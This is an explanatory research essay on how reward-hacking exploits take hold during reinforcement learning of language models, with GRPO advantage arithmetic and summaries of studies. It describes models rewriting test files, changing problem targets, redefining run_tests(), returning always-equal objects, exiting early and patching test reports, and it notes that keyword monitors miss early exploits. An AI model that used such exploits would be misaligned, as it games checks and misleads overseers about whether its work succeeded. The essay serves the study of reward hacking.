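# Why some reward exploits are learned readily and others resist being learned

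## What has to happen before a loophole becomes a habit

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an AI system a high score in training without doing what its designers wanted. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader usually checks a proxy that is easier to measure than what the designers care about. For example, it may run software tests to judge whether code works, or use a second language model to compare an answer with a reference. Most such proxies have several loopholes, which are flaws that reward unwanted behaviour. An exploit is a behaviour that earns reward through one of these loopholes.

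Training turns some exploits into habits but not others that earn the same reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small environment built around a number game, in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that reaches a target. The model can edit both the problem file and the test file that checks its answer, so it can cheat by changing the target to a number it can reach or by rewriting the test so that everything passes. Of eight off-the-shelf models, six adopted neither trick and got better at the game. One of the other two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, cheated on about 60% of problems, always by changing the target rather than the test.

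The team then trained the resistant models to imitate 15,600 examples (supervised fine-tuning), about 1.2% of which contained cheating. When reinforcement learning followed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had ignored both loopholes the first time, began to cheat within 100 steps and ended up doing so on 96.3% of problems, always by rewriting the test.

Models also learn planted loopholes unevenly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a fixed bonus to a language-model grader's score whenever a response had a chosen feature. On an instruction-following task, the model began to exploit a bonus for certain words at step 116, one for a particular format at step 301 and one for self-praise at step 478. It never exploited an equal bonus for phrases of blessing.

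### Exploitable in principle

Researchers call the model in training a policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. A rollout is one sampled attempt, from prompt to final score. Training optimizes the proxy reward, and the true reward measures what the designers wanted. In the number game, the proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns "True", while the true reward is 1 only if the expression reaches the original target and uses each number exactly once. Khalifa and colleagues kept the true reward out of training and used it to count rollouts with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

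*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In the paper's example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning just the other two rooms earns 0 and 2. The proxy is therefore hackable. If it counts both the attic and the bedroom, no change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

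The robot's second proxy is a rare case, and it depends on the robot having only a few fixed plans to choose from. Skalse and colleagues proved that once every possible randomised policy is allowed, a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, so practically every useful reward is hackable. They also made no assumptions about how optimisation moves from one policy to another, so their definition determines whether a proxy can be exploited, but not whether a given learner will exploit it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition, under which a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than some ordinary base policy. This definition also assumes perfect optimisation, and real training runs stop well short of that.

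### What one paid rollout does to the model

A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its parameters fix the probability of each token. Policy-gradient training samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and shifts the parameters so that good responses become more probable and bad ones less so. For a prompt x and a sampled response y, the change in the parameters θ is proportional to

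A · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy assigns to the response, and the gradient ∇ is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. The advantage A measures how much better the response scored than a baseline. The update makes the response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The formula includes only responses that the policy sampled.

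The studies in this field mostly use a method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and takes the comparison from a group of responses to the same prompt. It samples the group, scores every member, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

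Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Every token in a response receives the same advantage. If a response opens with a page of legitimate work and ends by overwriting the test, the update reinforces both parts equally.

Take a group of eight in which one rollout uses an exploit and earns 1, while seven honest attempts fail and earn 0. The mean is 0.125. The exploit lies 0.875 above it and each failure 0.125 below. The squared deviations add up to 0.875, and dividing by seven gives a variance of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.354. The exploit's advantage is 0.875 / 0.354, or about 2.47, and each failure receives −0.35. (As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by eight instead of seven gives 2.65.) The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives:

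| Rollouts paid | Advantage of each paid rollout | Advantage of each unpaid rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

The calculation treats exploits and honest solutions alike. If three honest solutions and one exploit get the reward, each has an advantage of +0.94. A single rewarded exploit therefore gets the largest advantage on prompts that the policy seldom solves honestly. *RePO* (2025) notes that when all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantage is zero and the training signal vanishes. If the exploit is the only rollout rewarded, the size of its reward doesn't affect its advantage, so an exploit that gets 0.1 while the other seven rollouts get 0 still has an advantage of 2.47.

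GRPO limits how far one batch can move the policy. With a common clipping limit of 20%, a batch stops pushing up a token's probability once it has risen from 1% to 1.2%. *DeepSeekMath* also penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. A rare exploit therefore has to appear and be rewarded repeatedly before it becomes a habit.

### The chain of conditions

For a loophole to become a habit, the policy must sample the exploit, the grader must reward it, the reward must exceed the group's average, the update must make the exploit more frequent, and the gain must carry over to other prompts. Each batch is sampled from the policy that the previous batch produced, so the exploit stops spreading if any of these steps fails.

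A policy can fail to sample an exploit often enough to learn it, even when the judge would frequently reward it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026, *Which Loopholes Get Found?*) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with a second language model as the only judge. One of their judges marks a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63% of problems. Yet the ordinary version of the policy produced only 5 exploits of any known kind in 76,800 rollouts against that judge, and none became a habit.

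For most of their runs, Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy in advance to produce the exploits from the start. This did not help when the judge did not reward them. The judge xVerify accepted each of the 14 exploit strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and none of the six runs with xVerify led to an exploit.

An exploit also has to earn a higher reward than the other responses in its group. In one run, the policy often imitated a system message, and the judge accepted this 30% of the time. But the judge accepted 26% of the starting policy's responses overall. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, gives an average advantage of about 0.09 per use, and the imitation did not become more common. An unsupported assurance that the answer was correct, which the judge accepted 61% of the time, had an average advantage of about 0.8 and came to dominate.

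The link from advantage to frequency is harder to isolate. The clearest case is the format bonus in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Nearly all of their exploits spread by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset, but the required format did not. When asked directly, the model produced that format 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features. Wang and colleagues suggest that a behaviour the model can barely produce on request takes many more updates to stabilise. The rest of the reward also shapes each update. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a set of small experiments with secret bonuses for particular words, adds that the main task must not dominate the update.

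Most training runs could not turn an exploit into a habit if learning it on one prompt did not carry over to others. Lyu and colleagues trained for 300 steps with 32 prompts per step, drawn from 2,229 problems, so each problem came up about four times and received some 34 rollouts in all. An exploit with a 2% chance per rollout would appear, on average, less than once per problem during the run. It can become more common only because rewarding it on one problem makes it more likely on problems the policy has not yet seen.

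Models may be slow to learn exploits if their ability to hack on request doesn't carry over to prompts that don't ask for it. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. In reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. The group then fine-tuned several models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to hack, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without the request, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that this poor transfer explains Qwen's slow learning, but the fine-tuning test supports that only indirectly.

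The best-known exploit in the field easily meets all these conditions. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way. A boat that steers more or less at random will hit some targets, so the agent needed little luck to start learning the behaviour. Every hit earned points, so the agent was rewarded throughout each attempt instead of once at the end, and circling earned more than finishing the race could. The trick also didn't have to work across thousands of different problems, because the lagoon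 was always in the same place.

### Measuring when an exploit takes hold

Researchers describe how an exploit is learned by its onset (the training step at which it passes a stated frequency), how fast it grows afterwards, and how often it occurs at the end of training. Onset doesn't always predict growth. The format exploit of Wang and colleagues had a middling onset but grew unusually slowly. Growth was much faster in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), where hacks already made up 56.2% of the starting policy's accepted responses. After only 20 rounds of 16 responses each, the grader accepted 99.4% of test responses, up from 69.5%, but only 2.2% were correct, down from 30.5%. Onset is of little use in this case because the exploit was common from the start.

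No common threshold exists. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, a study of 325 training runs on coding problems, wait until half of all rollouts hack. Others use much lower bars or combine several signals:

| Study | Onset is the first step at which |
|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | an exploit's share of test responses is at least 5 points above its starting level, in two evaluations running |
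| Deng and colleagues | at least half of the rollouts hack |
| Prime Intellect | half of the responses contain the secretly rewarded word |
| Wang and colleagues | the gap between proxy and clean reward, and the exploit's share of high-scoring responses, both pass set levels |

The choice of threshold matters little when growth is fast. In Prime Intellect's runs, the word "silver" went from near 0 to about half of all responses in roughly 20 steps. The choice matters a good deal when growth is slow. Wang and colleagues tried 12 pairs of thresholds on every run, and the resulting onsets for the format exploit ranged from step 301 to step 443. In another of Prime Intellect's runs, the word "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% of responses when training stopped at step 100, so it has no onset under the 50% rule, though a 5-point rule would have placed one well before the end.

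Exploits within one run share the same learning rate, prompts and number of rollouts, so the order in which they are learned depends mostly on differences between the exploits themselves. The step at which exploitation starts also depends on those shared settings. Deng and colleagues kept the starting policy fixed and got very different onsets by changing the order of the prompts, the number of rollouts or the learning rate. They also found that some policies that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the halfway mark.

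Chance also affects when an exploit takes hold. Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five runs to predict the median onset of five more with identical settings, and their predictions were off by 23.5% on average. The order in which exploits take hold seems steadier, at least in the one study that predicted it in advance. Lyu and colleagues ranked exploits by exposure, the expected number of rewarded uses per training step, and the top-ranked exploit came first in all 12 of their main runs where one took hold. But in 9 of the 21 main runs that combined planted exploits with hard problems, no exploit took hold within 300 steps.

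## How often the starting model already produces the exploit

Propensity is the probability that a policy produces a given exploit when nothing in the prompt asks for it. For an exploit e and a prompt x, it is the combined probability of all the responses that use the exploit:

q(e, x) = Σ π(y | x), over every response y that uses e

The exploit's overall propensity is the average of q over the training prompts. Researchers can't list every possible response, so they estimate it by sampling responses and counting how many use the exploit.

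How often a model produces an exploit depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often it picks less probable tokens. In the number game of Khalifa and colleagues, the trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of problems when it always picked the most probable token, but on 85.0% at a temperature of 1. The rate at the training temperature is the relevant one for predicting what a model will learn.

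The same average propensity can also come from different distributions of exploits across problems. A propensity of 1% may mean that the model uses the exploit in one of every hundred attempts at each problem, or in every attempt at one problem in a hundred. In the first case, about 8% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one exploit, which earns more reward than any failures in its group. In the second, all eight rollouts in an affected group earn the same reward, so GRPO does not reinforce the exploit.

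Propensity differs from ability, which is how often the model succeeds at the exploit when the prompt asks for it. It also differs from knowledge, since a model may describe a trick correctly and never use it in its own code. And it is narrower than a general disposition to look for exploits. In one of Khalifa and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. After three failed attempts, it writes that the problem statement may contain an error and changes the target to 175, the value of its last expression. The model has a high propensity for this exploit, but its reasoning shows little sign of searching for loopholes.

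### Equal ability, unequal propensity

EleutherAI's coding problems show how much a model's ability to use an exploit can differ from its propensity to do so. The problems cover 26 types of exploit, from inserting a particular string as a comment to altering the inputs the grader uses to work out the expected answers. Each problem contains a hint, disguised as a specification, log or error message, from which a model could in principle deduce the exploit.

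Even so, reinforcement learning barely taught Qwen 3 models to exploit. The group worked mainly with the 8B and 14B versions. It tried single attempts and repeated attempts with feedback, and varied the mix of exploits and the training settings. It measured hacking as the gap between the rewards from an exploitable grader and a secure one. In its published example run, this gap grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Some of the gap wasn't hacking, because honest attempts with bugs also passed graders that had too few tests.

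In the fine-tuning comparison, which used 371 examples of 13 exploit types, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B were equally able to exploit on request. A test that only asked them to cheat would therefore have made them look equally risky. But GPT-OSS exploited unprompted about 25% of the time and Qwen under 5%, so a group of eight rollouts would contain two exploits on average from GPT-OSS and fewer than 0.4 from Qwen.

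Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request. There were a few exceptions, such as replacing the grader's functions with fake ones, which both models managed only after fine-tuning. EleutherAI planned to run reinforcement learning on GPT-OSS, which would have tested whether its higher propensity to exploit led to faster learning. But the follow-up study used imitation training instead, partly because of software problems, so this remains untested in EleutherAI's environment.

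### How a few examples plant an exploit

Khalifa and colleagues changed the starting policy directly, then trained it with reinforcement learning. In the prompt for their number game, they told the model that it would get a reward only if the test passed, and they didn't forbid changes to the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were the only off-the-shelf models that learned to cheat.

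The cheating examples got into the fine-tuning data unintentionally. The team collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally rewrote the checker when it could not find an answer. The team then kept every solution that passed the test, as is common practice. Successful cheats also pass the test, so the 1.2% of solutions that cheated, roughly 190 examples, stayed in.

All the fine-tuned models began reinforcement learning with a hacking rate close to zero, but the rate rose to between 80% and 90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Each training step had eight rollouts for each of 32 problems, so a model that cheated at the rate found in its fine-tuning examples would produce about three exploits per step. That would hardly show on a chart but would give training something to reinforce. When the team removed the roughly 190 cheating examples and repeated the procedure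 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero throughout, which shows that those examples were responsible rather than fine-tuning itself.

To find out how much the share of cheating matters, the team built fine-tuning sets of exactly 2,000 examples and swapped honest solutions for cheats. Because the size of the set never changed, any difference between runs came from the share of cheats. The table gives the approximate hacking rates that three smaller models reached:

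| Model | 5% cheating examples | 10% or 20% cheating examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

In all three models, hacking took longest to rise sharply when the share of cheats was 5%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of cheats affected only how soon the model reached its final hacking rate.

The share of cheats in the fine-tuning data seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating on about 80% of problems after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples that included 100 cheats, but on less than 20% after fine-tuning on 15,599 examples that included roughly 190. The larger set also contained many more honest solutions, which may have made the model better at solving problems honestly or less likely to cheat. The results for Qwen2.5-3B are consistent with this. It ended up cheating on about 60% of problems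 without fine-tuning, but on only 19% after fine-tuning on a set that was 95% honest.

Llama-3.1-8B's exploit rate stayed near zero even after the fine-tuning that corrupted the Qwen models of similar size. Its low starting rate can't be the whole explanation, because those Qwen models started near zero too. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may be responsible. EleutherAI found Llama models much worse than Qwen models at finding exploits even on request, so limited ability could also contribute. But not every Llama model resists, as Llama-3.2-3B shows. The test that varied the share of cheats included only the smaller models, so a larger share might have worked on Llama-3.1-8B as well.

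Fine-tuning also seems to have determined which exploit the models learned. Both exploits earn the same reward, but Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had no fine-tuning, only ever changed the target, while the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done. The two models also differ in size, which could explain some or all of the difference. Still, one would expect this result if reinforcement learning amplifies whichever rewarded exploit the policy already samples.

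Training also seems to have made the models more disposed to exploit in general, beyond learning a single trick. Khalifa and colleagues tested them on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before training to 38% afterwards. These solutions usually hard-coded the expected answers, which is a different exploit from rewriting a checker. Measuring the propensity for one known exploit would therefore have missed the change.

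### Exploits too rare to count

Plain sampling can miss rare exploits. If 1,000 responses contain no exploit, the propensity could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. In its follow-up study, EleutherAI tried to estimate much lower rates with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events.

Suppose the model begins one response in a million with a line of reasoning that leads to the exploit half the time. Plain sampling would need about two million responses to catch one such exploit. Importance sampling uses a second model that writes this opening more often, say once in a hundred responses, and lets the original model complete the response. Each exploit is then weighted by the original model's probability of writing the opening divided by the second model's, here 1/10,000. The weighted average is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.0001, or one in two million, which matches the original model's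 true rate.

EleutherAI applied this to GPT-OSS 20B while fine-tuning it on one set of exploits and testing it on another. The second model was a copy of GPT-OSS that had learned to write exploits without any reasoning before them. When this copy did reason, its reasoning steered towards exploits but still looked fairly natural to the original model. The group compared the estimates with the rates it got from brute-force sampling:

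| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The first three estimates are too low by two to five orders of magnitude. The last is above 100%, which shows how noisy the method is. The measured rate at the first checkpoint is also rough, since it is based on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts.

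The early estimates failed because all of the method's openings contained reasoning about exploits, which most of the model's early exploits seem to have lacked. When EleutherAI searched the model's real exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass", it found none in three of the four exploits at checkpoint 6, in 62.5% of the 56 at checkpoint 15, and in only 16.7% at checkpoint 44. Most early exploits looked accidental, with ordinary reasoning that happened to end in code the grader accepted. A keyword search can miss intentions that the model expresses in other words, but the trend is large. It also fits the example of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which blamed an error in the problem before changing the target. A monitor that searches a model's reasoning for plans to cheat could therefore miss the early exploits from which a habit develops.

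Although the estimates were far off, their trend seemed to predict which exploits would emerge. EleutherAI used the first three checkpoints to predict whether each exploit's rate would later exceed 10%. The AUC was 1.00, which means that every exploit that emerged ranked above every one that didn't. With only the first two checkpoints, the AUC was 0.90. But the test was easy, because eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data and only two from the model trained on exploits. The method mostly had to distinguish a model that was learning exploits from models that were not. The experiment also involved no reinforcement learning.

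A simpler predictor measured the probability the model assigned to a few example exploits placed directly after the prompt, with no reasoning in between. It did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.45. Propensity is the total probability of all responses that use an exploit, and a few examples can give a poor estimate of that total.

### A rare exploit that took over

Exploits that the starting model rarely produces still matter, because training can make them common. In a coding environment built on medium and hard LeetCode problems, the grader runs a function called run_tests(), and a loophole lets the model replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. The prompt mentions the name but not that the model can replace the function. Before training, Qwen3-4B used or attempted this exploit in only 0.09% of its responses, but every ordinary training run was exploiting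 it within about 100 steps. After 200 steps, the models cheated on about 79% of test problems, and in another 14% of cases they gave a correct answer but still replaced the tests. Models that had the same training without the loophole cheated about 0% of the time.

With 256 rollouts per step, even a starting rate of 0.09% gives about one exploit attempt every four or five steps, or around 18 in the first 80 steps even if the rate never rises. Each group contained 16 rollouts, and an exploit that succeeds while the other 15 rollouts fail has an advantage of 3.75. A few successes can therefore raise the rate, which leads to more successes.

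One likely reason EleutherAI had trouble with the same model family is that it divided about 750 problems among 26 exploits, each with its own grader, so each exploit had far fewer chances to appear and to be useful again. The LeetCode environment has a single exploit that works the same way on all 992 training problems, so a success on one problem is useful on every other. An exploit's starting rate therefore means little unless we also know how many chances the model has to use it. Deng and colleagues found in *SimHack* that even with the same training set-up, the starting rate does not determine the exploit's onset.

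### Teaching the model about the exploit first

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether models that learn to hack their training tasks go on to misbehave elsewhere, so they needed models that hacked. They told the model about specific exploits before reinforcement learning, through either invented documents or the prompt, rather than wait for it to find them by chance. A model that has read about an exploit has some chance of trying it, and training can then reinforce the behavior.

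Anthropic's models and training methods are not public, so Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two Olmo models (7B and 32B) and two GPT-OSS models (20B and 120B) on programming problems with three exploits. A program could return an object that compares as equal to every expected answer, quit with a success code before the tests ran, or add a file that changed the test report to "passed".

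For the document route, the team fine-tuned each model on about 70,000 invented news articles, blog posts and research papers about these exploits. When asked general questions about reward hacking, a test of knowledge, the fine-tuned models mentioned the specific exploits 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for models not trained on the documents. To measure propensity, the team gave the models coding problems with no hint about the exploits. The fine-tuned models used the exploits only very rarely, and the original models never did.

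That small difference was enough for both Olmo models to learn to hack in both of their reinforcement learning runs, but neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack in either run. The team also had to encourage exploration by sampling larger groups and letting a token's probability rise further in each update, so the documents may not have been enough by themselves.

Prompts worked more reliably than documents. When the prompt described the exploits but told the model not to use them, all four models learned to hack under most settings of the penalty for drifting from the original model. All four also learned to hack when the team accidentally combined documents with this prompt. GPT-OSS could therefore learn these exploits, but documents alone did not make it use them often enough to do so.

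This is surprising after EleutherAI's experiment, in which GPT-OSS 20B began to exploit unprompted much more readily than Qwen. The difference may be due to the kind of training, because EleutherAI trained on coding answers that contained exploits, while the documents only described them. Imitating such answers makes a model more likely to exploit in situations where exploiting is rewarded, but reading descriptions may not have that effect. The choice of starting models may also explain the result. Golechha and colleagues used Olmo models that had not yet had any assistant training, but they used the finished versions of GPT-OSS, which OpenAI had already trained to behave well.

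In a smaller experiment, they changed only the prompt, training Olmo-7B six times with different instructions. Some encouraged hacking, and one forbade it. The model learned to hack every time, and it learned fastest when the instructions encouraged it. Each prompt had only one run, so chance could explain some of the differences, but the result supports the idea that a higher initial rate of hacking speeds up learning when everything else stays the same.

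### Can training add what the model never samples?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create new behaviour or only makes existing behaviour more frequent. The answer determines whether a developer could list a model's likely exploits before training, but most of the evidence concerns honest problem-solving.

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples solves a problem. If a single sample succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92%. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, it should raise pass@1 a lot and pass@k very little when k is large.

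*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 samples per problem. The base models could also solve almost all the problems that the trained models could. They gave a high probability to the trained models' answers, although the team checked this on only two problems. Imitating a stronger model did expand the range of solvable problems, which is consistent with how fine-tuning introduced cheating in the number game.

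Other results support this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level mathematics problems that a model got right only after training, and the original model solved all 29 within 64 samples. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) used arithmetic with scrambled symbols. A model fine-tuned on only one solution method levelled off at 50–60% on harder problems, while a model fine-tuned on two methods reached at least 95% because it learned which one to use for which problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge. Fine-tuning data that contains both honest solutions and cheats gives a model a similar choice, but the cheat may work on every problem.

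Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can also teach abilities the starting model lacks. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues first taught a model individual operations on strings of text. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to combine them in ways it had not seen, including chains longer than any in training. More next-token prediction training on the same data did not teach it to do this. Some researchers also claim that very long training runs can make previously unreachable problems solvable. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a team that cancelled such a run after finding that its trained model solved 19 of 30 problems within 64 samples, while the base model solved 20. The team had not tried the special recipe behind the claims, so its result does not refute them.

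Pass@k can also fall while a model gains new abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that training made some problems solvable that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. A larger number of other problems became unsolvable, so the total fell. Part of the apparent gain could be sampling luck, but when they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

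This is consistent with the rule that training can reinforce only what the policy samples, because Chen and colleagues gave failures a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's average. Each update made the sampled failures less likely, which left more probability for everything else, including responses that the model had not yet produced. Ordinary GRPO can't do this within a group where every attempt fails, because all the advantages are zero. With other training methods, though, an exploit could in principle become more likely before the model first produces it.

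Studies differ on how much reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a small gain for models that use tools, from 243 to 251 solvable problems out of 300, and none in pure mathematics. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a trillion-parameter model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing. On that account, the view that training adds new abilities and the view that it makes existing ones more reliable each describe part of the same run.

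Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile the findings by asking whether the starting model can carry out each step of the solution separately, and whether it ever produces the whole solution within the number of samples available in training. In experiments with three small models, some could reliably perform every step but never sampled a complete solution, and reinforcement learning did not help them. After a modest amount of fine-tuning on complete solutions, these models occasionally produced one, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains. The contaminated examples in the number game had the same effect on cheating.

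If training only reweights behaviours that the starting model already produces, developers could look for learnable exploits in advance by sampling from that model. They would need many samples, since a 95% chance of seeing the LeetCode exploit at least once takes about 3,300. A 200-step training run in that environment draws 51,200, so an exploit too rare to show up in a typical safety test may still turn up many times in training. But training may also combine familiar steps into new behaviour. In that case, even a perfect search of the starting model would give an incomplete list, and developers would have to keep looking during training.

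One study in this dispute did track something close to an exploit. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model to shorten strings of symbols by fixed rules. The reward depended on the format and the final symbol, so an illegal step that led to the right symbol still earned the reward. On the 32 hardest problems, the original model found no solution in 1,024 samples per problem, while the trained model could reliably solve such problems within 16 samples. It did so mainly by merging several legal steps into one, and illegal steps stayed rare.

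The loophole was available and the model sampled illegal steps, but these occurred more often in failed attempts than in successful ones. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts succeed, and an illegal step occurs in one success and nine failures. Each success has an advantage of +1.68 and each failure −0.56, so the illegal step receives a total of 1.68 − 5.03 = −3.35 and becomes less common. Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a model to imitate its own successful attempts, and it accumulated many more illegal steps. In the example above, that method would discard the nine failures and copy the success that contains the illegal step. The filter that let o4-mini's cheats into the number game also has this weakness.

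## How long a rare exploit takes to take off

A rare exploit becomes common in two stages. First, the policy has to sample the exploit and the grader has to reward it. Further rewards then make the exploit common gradually, because each one makes it only slightly more likely. Both stages take longer when the policy has a lower propensity to use the exploit. The length of the first stage depends only on how often the exploit earns a reward, while the second also depends on how the training method turns rewards into updates.

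### Waiting for the first reward

Suppose each training step has N rollouts, and each rollout contains the exploit with probability p. The chance of seeing the exploit at least once in a step is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When Np is small, this is close to Np, so the exploit first appears after about 1/(Np) steps. If the grader rewards only a fraction a of exploits, the first rewarded one takes about 1/(aNp) steps, which is one divided by the exposure (the expected number of rewarded exploits per step).

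With 256 rollouts per step, an exploit with a propensity of 1% turns up in almost every step. At 0.01%, the average wait for its first appearance is 39 steps. At one in a million, it is about 3,900 steps, 13 times the length of the runs by Lyu and colleagues. Individual waits vary widely. When the average is 39 steps, the exploit has a 37% chance of not having appeared after 39 steps and a 5% chance of not having appeared after 117.

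Honest solutions to hard problems involve the same wait. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) estimates that, for a prompt with a small success rate ρ and M rollouts per group, it takes about 1/(Mρ) groups to get one with any success. The problem also arose in training the language model ZAYA1-8B. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) lists three usual causes of training plateaus, including prompts that were "effectively impossible under the current rollout budget".

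### Climbing from rare to common

A model with a single parameter is enough to show how the climb depends on rarity. There is one prompt, and the policy either uses the exploit, which always earns 1, or does something else, which always earns 0. The parameter θ, called a logit, sets the exploit's probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ)

A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times that amount, or roughly p times that amount while the exploit is rare. The derivation below also assumes small updates that follow the average gradient, without sampling noise, and omits constants such as the learning rate.

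Plain policy-gradient training climbs the expected reward, which here equals p. The slope of p with respect to θ is about p, so θ rises at a rate of p, and p itself rises at a rate of p × p:

dp/dt = p²

A rare exploit takes off slowly for two reasons. The policy seldom samples it, so training seldom reinforces it, and a given change in θ has little effect on a small probability. Solving the equation shows that rising from p to a much higher probability takes a time of about 1/p.

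Other training methods remove some of this slowness. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that, when rewards are 0 or 1, many training methods amount to gradient ascent on an increasing function of the success probability p. For REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, that function is p itself. For rejection sampling, which trains the model to imitate its successful responses, it is close to ln p. The slope of ln p is 1/p, which cancels one of the two factors of p. The exploit's probability then grows exponentially, so it takes off in a time proportional to ln(1/p), where p is its starting probability.

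GRPO lies in between. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is about √p when a rare exploit is the only rewarded response. Davis and Recht found that, with very large groups, GRPO climbs a function based on arcsin √p. In the one-logit model, p then rises at a rate of p^1.5, so the climb takes a time of about 2/√p, where p is the starting value.

| Update | Climb from 1% | Climb from 0.01% | Ratio |
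|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient, 1/p | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| GRPO with very large groups, 2/√p | 20 | 200 | 10 |
| Multiplicative update, ln(1/p) | 4.6 | 9.2 | 2 |

The units differ from row to row, so only the ratios are comparable.

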